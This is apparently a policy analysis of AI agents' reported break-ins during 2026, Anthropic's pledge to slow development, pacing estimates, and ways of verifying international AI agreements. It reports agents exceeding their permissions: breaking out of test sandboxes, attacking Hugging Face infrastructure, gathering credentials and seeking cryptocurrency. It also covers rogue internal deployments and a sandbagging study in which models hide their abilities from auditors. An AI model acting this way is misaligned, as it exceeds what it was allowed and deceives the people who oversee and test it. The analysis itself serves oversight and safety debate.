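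OpenAI and Anthropic have both called the incidents "warning shots", arguing that a more capable model with the same tendencies would do far more harm. But the conditions were unusual, because most of these agents had been told to hack something and nearly all the normal safeguards were off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Newer models also do better on most of the tests, so more capable models aren't necessarily harder to control.

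This reply works well for customers using a finished product, but less well for the companies themselves. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* points out that developers run their most capable models internally first, often months before release and with broad permissions. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the RubyGems agents apparently had no instruction to hack anything. Although the incidents came about through setup errors, they do look like warnings about correcting AI systems, but they are much weaker evidence about permanent loss of control.

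### What would count as evidence of permanent loss

In the published accounts, the agents depended on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. None is known to have kept itself running afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. The agents of that time lacked the judgement and reliability to make a rogue deployment survive a serious investigation, and METR did not claim that they could take over. But the assessment period ended in mid-March, before OpenAI began training the model that led the July attack.

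Some insiders think permanent loss of control is likely enough to plan for. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. The figure appears in a sceptical reply to Amodei by the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上，若真发生会多恐怖？* (胡, 2026). Hu argues that AI has no hands, so it would need human accomplices to make a deadly virus, and that wiping the world's databases would cause chaos but not extinction. Both points are fair, and Hubinger's number is an opinion. But people could permanently lose control of AI without dying, and an agent with money can hire accomplices. Mythos 5 looked, unsuccessfully, for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed.

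Since nobody could study a permanent loss and then try again, any useful evidence has to come from smaller events and from experiments. Several kinds would shift the odds:

- An agent keeps running after its developer has found it and tried to stop it, or makes a competent attempt to. A single confirmed case would matter more than another hundred breakouts.
- Agents pursue aims that outlast their task. There was a faint sign of this in July, when some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials for the group.
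- Agents deceive people, and not just an automatic scorer. METR (2026) grades incidents both by how far an agent knowingly overstepped and by what it did to avoid detection. The Claude cases involved a lot of overstepping and, on Anthropic's account, no attempt to hide evidence.
- Expert teams try to remove an agent from a network that it is trying to hold. If defenders kept winning easily against the newest models, that would be real evidence against Amodei's larger claim.
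- Retrained models behave well in situations that they can't distinguish from real use. This would show that correction works, though Anthropic expects such testing to become harder as models grow more capable.

Amodei's forecast is less informative than it sounds because he said "as little as" six months. Six months from his essay is mid-March 2027, but a spring without an incident would be little evidence against the forecast.

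## Anthropic's pledge to slow down, compared with its conduct

According to Stanciuc, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that "every successive AI technology that we release is actually safe". He named no test result that would require the company to stop, and he left Anthropic to judge what is safe.

The wording of the pledge therefore can't show whether Anthropic is keeping it. Anthropic's conduct is more informative, but "slow down" can mean several things, which protect against different dangers.

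### What a company can slow

A frontier model first goes through pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The company's own staff then start using it before customers do. Research on the next model continues throughout, and the newest model does a growing share of that work.

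- Delaying a release keeps the model away from outsiders who might misuse it. Staff can still use it, including to build its successor.
- Delaying training means that the model does not exist yet, so nobody can misuse it, steal it or lose control of it. But research continues, and the training may start later with better methods.
- Slowing research, by giving it fewer people, less computing power or weaker AI assistants, affects every later model. It is also the hardest of these for outsiders to see.

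Amodei's words most naturally describe a delayed release. A delay would help against misuse, because a bioterrorist needs access to the model. It would help much less against loss of control, since the break-ins of summer 2026 all came from the companies' own tests and internal work.

### Anthropic's position before the speech

Anthropic had earlier made a firmer promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued. According to Time, the new policy still promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders judged both that the company was leading the AI race and that the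 risk of catastrophe was significant.

In June Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. All the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. According to Fudan University's summary of what appears to be the same proposal, Anthropic wanted other labs to take part because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer.

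In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies agreed in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once.

Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, eleven days before the speech. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The other was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which was the basis for his warning about swarms of rogue agents.

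He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do both, so researchers can study alignment problems in them directly. He thought the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities and they used the time to work on alignment.

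But the essay came with conditions. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
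3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first of the three steps. The slowing came in the other two, and Amodei's argument that Anthropic could slow without losing its commercial position, or the United States its lead, depended on others slowing too. For most of 2026 Anthropic had argued that slowing alone would achieve little, but Amodei told the Council that it would slow as much as necessary, without making this conditional on what its rivals did. He may have decided to go further, or he may have condensed a longer position into one sentence of a short speech.

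The evaluators matter to the pledge because they are the closest thing it has to an outside judge. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment on the day of the essay. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He candidly admitted that Anthropic's own reports were not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Inspectors with access are a good response to that problem, but he described their job as verifying, reporting and helping to assess. Unlike bank supervisors, they have no regulator behind them who can order the company to stop.

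### What Anthropic did after the speech

On 9 November, 47 days after the speech, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the model scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled roughly four months of progress at that rate.

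The release doesn't break the pledge, because Amodei had promised safe models, not delayed releases. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model for approved users, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox it used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also flagged possible testing more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes the low figure less trustworthy. Still, Anthropic had just advanced the frontier even though it wanted the whole field to have more time.

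Three weeks later Anthropic did slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for American AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily:

- It had paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it improved its misuse filters.
- It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
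- It had held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model to research more capable ones.

The pause in releases matches the pledge almost exactly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei's statement was about future models, so he was not admitting that the filters on Fable 5.2 were inadequate. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, which raises the question of how much better its filters were.

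The other measures go further than Amodei's pledge to the Council, which covered only Anthropic's releases. Together they are decent evidence that the pledge was not empty, and that Anthropic no longer considers it pointless to slow down if other developers don't.

Some early reports confused the release pause with the training delay. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and that this gave researchers six more weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay in training, despite its headline. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) correctly reported a pause in general releases. The difference matters for checking Anthropic's conduct later, because the training delay runs to January, with a possible extension, while the release pause has a condition but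 no end date.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thought it was tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

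The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. The forecasters compared when AI reaches a given level with and without a delay, across a wide range of possible futures, and reported the median difference. They assumed that Anthropic would stop one pretraining run but continue its research. Researchers would therefore keep finding better methods during the six weeks, with help from the same AI models, and the next run would benefit from those methods. Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

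Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that better algorithms were the main cause of the recent growth in what models can do, ahead of bigger training runs. If so, holding back one large run does not affect the main source of progress.

Lifland expected more from the 14-day wait, because it would apply to every new frontier model. If each model starts work on its successor two weeks late, the lost time accumulates. He estimated that keeping up the wait while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and put the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability,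 at 37 days. Both estimates depend on one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar rough estimate without a computer model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach AI of decisive power. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days if research stopped completely during each wait, and by less in practice because staff could carry on with the previous model. Gould and Bostock give the same reason for their low figure, noting that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

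| Measure | Estimated delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, every new model | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait, every new model | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, every new model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |

Amodei wants governments to impose the longer wait in the table on all frontier companies, for 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could also grow. But all of these figures are far below the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

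These are forecasts of something that has never happened, by people who expect AI research to speed up very sharply. If it speeds up less, Anthropic would have more trouble making up the lost weeks, and the pretraining delay would matter more. The delay to Anthropic's next model could be close to the full six weeks.

Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for improving the alignment of the next model and the security of its weights. According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may matter more than the length of the delay, because those people are no longer making models more capable. How much that slows research depends on how many colleagues remain on their former teams and how much of the work Claude now does.

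The pause may not have slowed Anthropic down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a sham after such a public statement. That offers some reassurance that Anthropic didn't lie about pausing, but less that the pause changed its existing plans.

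### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

OpenAI has also slowed down, and for longer than one would guess from the speeches. One of its pauses, the eleven-day halt in September, was under way when Altman addressed the Council. The Central News Agency (中央社) quotes him as saying there that the industry could not refuse to slow down just because AI's benefits were so large.

| When | Company | What waited | How long |
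|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Model training, after the Hugging Face break-in | Not stated |
| From 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
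| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's account of the July pause, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports the August pause. OpenAI describes the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The July and September pauses followed failures, whereas Amodei stressed that no incident or credible sign of one prompted Anthropic's training delay. That is a point in his favour, since a company that waits for an accident may be too late. But OpenAI's September pause was broader while it lasted, because it stopped evaluations as well as training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable,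 verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Every entry in the table is ad hoc in his sense, because a company chose its timing and length.

OpenAI made a proposal that was closer to a rule on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

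OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a yardstick. If a model gives the actual next words an average log-probability of *L*, its perplexity is e^(−*L*). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone guessing among ten equally likely words. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable, so companies could agree not to go below some number until they understood their models well enough.

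Pachocki admitted four problems with limiting perplexity: labs' figures are hard to compare, perplexity isn't tied to any particular danger, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that companies could game the limit. For example, someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly. They still thought a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan objected that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not capture.

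OpenAI's idea includes a number that outsiders could in principle check, but it restrains OpenAI only once other companies agree to it. Anthropic's pledge has no such number, though it applies whatever other companies do. A unilateral pledge with a checkable number would be worth much more than either.

### The pressure to keep going

The Axios report calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather everybody slowed down than everybody raced, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. Amodei was honest in calling six weeks substantial, because a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by slowing down for that long.

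Anthropic's lead was smaller than that. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied with it, so Anthropic was not comfortably ahead when it paused.

Anthropic also has financial reasons not to slow down. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing fast, and new models are what it sells. It has also had public shareholders since November.

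Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the six-week delay. One day's trading has many causes, but the rise gives little reason to think investors saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice. They may have judged that Anthropic would lose little, or that avoiding an accident was worth more than the loss.

American antitrust law complicates a joint slowdown because it is much harder on rivals who agree to produce less than on one company that decides to do so alone. On 18 September, five days before the Council met, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the company leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei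 had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

This may help explain why Amodei told the Council what "we" at Anthropic would do, when his essay had asked the whole industry to act. A unilateral promise is legally safer than a joint one. It still carries some risk, because Altman made a similar promise at the same meeting and the subscribers could cite the two together, though courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than two companies responding alike to the same danger.

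### The critics and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's central charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. Those who want faster development presumably objected to something other than speed, so the statement is better evidence that the signers distrust Anthropic than that they agree on what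 it should do.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei gave Anthropic's answer in his second essay. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that a careful company at the front can lead the others to improve their practices, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still considered a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

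Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, put rough numbers on the reasoning. In his example, AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make things worse, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals and on the rivals' speed being fixed.

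Critics reject that second assumption. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He notes that Amodei himself says a company can lead on safety without leading on capability. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, with slow development as the fallback if China refuses.

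There is some evidence for Amodei's mechanism. He points out that the White House has since advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, and that OpenAI published its proposal for limits hours after his essay. But OpenAI had its own incidents to worry about and might have published it anyway. There is weaker evidence that leading requires a record-setting release every few months. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, because Anthropic could have held Fable 5.2 back for six weeks and remained close enough to the front to be heard.

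### How to tell whether Anthropic is keeping the pledge

Amodei gave no measure for judging the pledge, so outsiders have to look for signs that a company without a real commitment to it would be unlikely to produce.

- Anthropic publishes the standard of security and alignment it wanted before January, and the evaluators confirm that it met the standard before pretraining began. Johnson reports that these now include METR, SecureBio and Accenture. An extension past January would be stronger evidence still.
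- When general releases resume, Anthropic says how many harmful requests get past the new filters, and how many got past the old ones.
- The evaluators check from internal records that nobody used a new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Anthropic currently decides which models "advance the frontier" and so trigger the wait, and the evaluators should check that too.
- Anthropic discloses how it divides its computing power, and an auditor verifies the figures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that spends 64% on making models more capable and 4% on other research. A falling first figure would be direct evidence of slower research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year, the low end of what Amodei said he wanted.
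- An evaluator objects publicly to a release, and Anthropic delays it.
- A rival releases a clearly better model, and Anthropic holds back a finished one of its own because it is not yet safe. This would be the most convincing sign, because Anthropic would be losing customers every week that it waited.

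## Amodei's three proposals and how governments answered

Amodei told the Council that managing AI's risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He asked governments for narrow agreements that every country can support, ways for states to evaluate frontier models and check each other's commitments, and common testing standards with a system for reporting serious incidents. The narrow agreements require the least from governments. Verification is by far the hardest to build, and the other proposals would have little effect without it.

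### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Stanciuc reports that Amodei wanted the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Nearly every state has joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans the weapons themselves. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce or acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. That wording plainly covers a virus designed with an AI model's help. Article IV requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory, including terrorists, from making such weapons, and Resolution 1540 imposes a similar duty on all states.

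Read literally, then, Amodei's ban would forbid something that has been illegal for half a century. An AI clause would change something only if it added a duty that states don't clearly have now, such as:

- making sure that developers test their models for help with biological weapons before release, and hold back or safeguard any model that gives it
- securing the weights of such models and stopping anyone from publishing them
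- requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they order
- warning other states about serious attempts to misuse a model

The duty to stop publication would cause the most trouble. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so an effective clause would have to limit open models, which China and Hugging Face both promote.

The convention has also never had inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have allowed inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets.

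That leaves Article VI, under which a member can complain to the Security Council. Russia was the first to use it, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained.

AI makes enforcement even harder. A weapons laboratory needs equipment and produces waste, but someone who asks a model for advice may leave only a log on a company's server, or no log if the model runs on their own computer. A vaccine researcher might ask many of the same questions.

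Still, Amodei chose his example well, because the government most hostile to global AI rules had already offered to lead on enforcing the ban on biological weapons. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". That differs from Amodei's proposal, which is for states to check on AI itself. The convention's next review conference is due by 2027, and members could agree there that their duty to prevent biological weapons extends to AI models. That would be quicker than amending the treaty, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

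### What states could check, and what they could hide

Baker and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a state would have to defeat all six. But some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a government determined to beat it.

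| What to check | How | Who could do it | What a state could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Count chips, measure power use, confirm location | Inspectors from a rival state or an international agency | Smuggled chips; small sites |
| What the chips compute | Keep sealed records and rerun samples | The same, with trusted computers | Work on undeclared chips |
| Test results | Test the model directly | Government institutes, private evaluators | A second model; abilities the model conceals |
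| Conduct inside a company | Place evaluators in the company; protect whistleblowers | Private evaluators, regulators | Whatever falls outside the agreed access |

Hardware is the natural place to begin, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip declared to be in Texas isn't in Shanghai, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

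The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range suggests that the chips are hard to count. China also has reason to dislike tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected "back doors", citing American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips.

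Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing by having the operator store records of a training run and give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which would reveal any later changes. The inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments on a computer they trust. If the operator has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% falsified, 300 checks would give about a 95% chance. This method covers only the computers that the operator has declared.

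Tests of the finished model have a different weakness, because a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. In the UK AI Security Institute's study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. Training a suspect model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so they could be mistaken for models that were hiding abilities. Inspectors would therefore need permission to retrain a rival's model as well as test it, which few governments would grant lightly.

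Anyone can test an open model without permission. American government testers evaluated China's DeepSeek models in 2025 without any agreement with Beijing, because the company had published the weights. China can't do the same with Claude or GPT. An agreement on testing would therefore mostly give China access to American companies' models, at least while the best Chinese models stay open. This gives Washington a practical reason to resist, in addition to its stated ones.

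Evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic has already accepted, could see much more than outside testers, but only what the terms of their access allow. METR and Redwood Research learned a great deal about OpenAI's July agents, but their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's repairs worked. An evaluator from a private American organisation would also have trouble reassuring the Chinese government, and a Chinese evaluator would have at least as much trouble reassuring the American government.

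Hostile states have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic had loosely suggested as a template in June, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They monitored what left the gates for thirteen years. AI models would be harder to monitor this way, because an employee could carry a finished model out on a few drives, while missiles are large and have to be made in a factory.

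Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on hardware. Suppose they cut the computing needed for some dangerous ability by two thirds each year. A state that needs 30,000 chips today would need 10,000 next year and about 3,300 the year after, and each smaller site would be easier to hide. Kaplan argues that better algorithms now matter more than bigger training runs, which would make this a serious problem.

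Verification would therefore work best on the largest training runs, which matter most for loss of control. It would work worst on Amodei's example of a narrow agreement, because a group seeking a biological weapon could, with enough chips, run a copy of an existing frontier model instead of training one.

### Common tests and incident notices

Parts of Amodei's third proposal, for common testing standards and notice of serious incidents, already exist. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most capable models for dangers including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents to the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A California law passed the same year gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or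 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Several governments' AI institutes have tested models together since 2024, in a network whose founding members included the United States and Britain but not China.

Amodei's proposal would add the countries that these arrangements miss, above all China, and would make results from different companies comparable. Even results from a single company often can't be compared now. Anthropic's biology trials, for example, have used different time limits. A useful standard would specify the time allowed, the participants' experience, and whether the safeguards were on. It probably shouldn't specify the questions, because new models can make a test too easy within months, as happened with the AI Security Institute's hardest network, and diplomats can't agree on new questions that quickly.

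Governments would have to agree on which incidents require a notice. Only one of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents, the one in Australia, clearly involved a state, but the break-in at Hugging Face did more to bring about the Council meeting.

A duty to notify also starts only once somebody knows about the incident. OpenAI noticed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had ended it, and Australia heard about its own case "months later", according to a headline in The News International. If the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, a careless developer gets more time than a careful one, unless the rule also requires monitoring. The nuclear comparison is less helpful here. A Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted to an accident, but a rogue agent leaves no radiation to detect, and its victims may not know whose agent it was.

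### What the other briefers wanted

All four briefers asked for better reporting of AI incidents. Their agreement is surprising because they were two rival companies, a critic of both and the victim of one of the attacks.

| Briefer | Testing and standards | Incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notice of incidents significant to global security | A bioweapons ban; verification between states |
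| Altman | Common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks | Fast reporting and a system for classifying incidents | Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
| Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Delangue | Global standards for monitoring | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | More open-source AI |

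Altman's requests overlap most with Amodei's, though Altman put more weight on practical channels between governments, companies and the operators of power grids and similar systems. Reuters quotes him saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, and that competing countries have come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology". According to Xinhua, he also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He did not say who would judge that evidence, which a regulator would do under Bengio's licensing proposal.

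A licence would require a company to persuade a regulator before releasing a model, as drug makers must. Under common testing standards, a company tests its model, publishes the results and can release it whatever they show, unless some other law stops it. But a cautious regulator might block a model that would have done much more good than harm, and large companies usually cope with paperwork better than small ones. Licensing also needs a government willing to refuse a licence. The Council can't license anyone, so Bengio's request was in effect addressed to the few states where frontier companies operate, chiefly the United States.

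Bengio also rejected the companies' main excuse for not slowing down. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the race between them is "not a law of nature" but "the product of choices", and as answering "They can" to the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could. Even Altman agreed at the same meeting. According to ABC News, he denied that OpenAI was "locked in a race" that would prevent it from slowing. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 show that Bengio is right about delays of weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a delay of a year, during which a company might lose customers and staff to rivals. A licensing rule would reduce that risk too, because it would apply to every company in the country at once.

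Delangue was the only briefer whose company had been attacked. An agent trace is the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did. With the traces from July, Hugging Face could have worked out the attack much sooner. But traces can contain stolen passwords, private data and working methods for breaking into other systems. Sharing them first with the victims and a small group of investigators would keep most of the benefit without giving criminals instructions.

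Delangue told the Council that the biggest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. That is a fair argument for giving hospitals and small states good defensive tools, but it is less convincing for biology, where defenders can't patch the human body the way engineers patch software. Delangue's company depends on people sharing open models, so he has a commercial stake, as Amodei does.

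### How governments answered

In the replies the press reported, governments argued about whether the world should have common rules and, if so, where to write them. None of them addressed Amodei's proposals one by one.

The day before Amodei spoke, Trump used his speech to the General Assembly to reject what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", he said. ABC News adds that he promised to be "very careful" but said he would not stifle something he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

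Michael Kratsios put it more diplomatically in the Council. He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners but warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He had taken the same position there a year earlier, in a speech that the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised as a firm refusal to let the UN dictate American policy. So the summer's break-ins had not visibly changed the American position.

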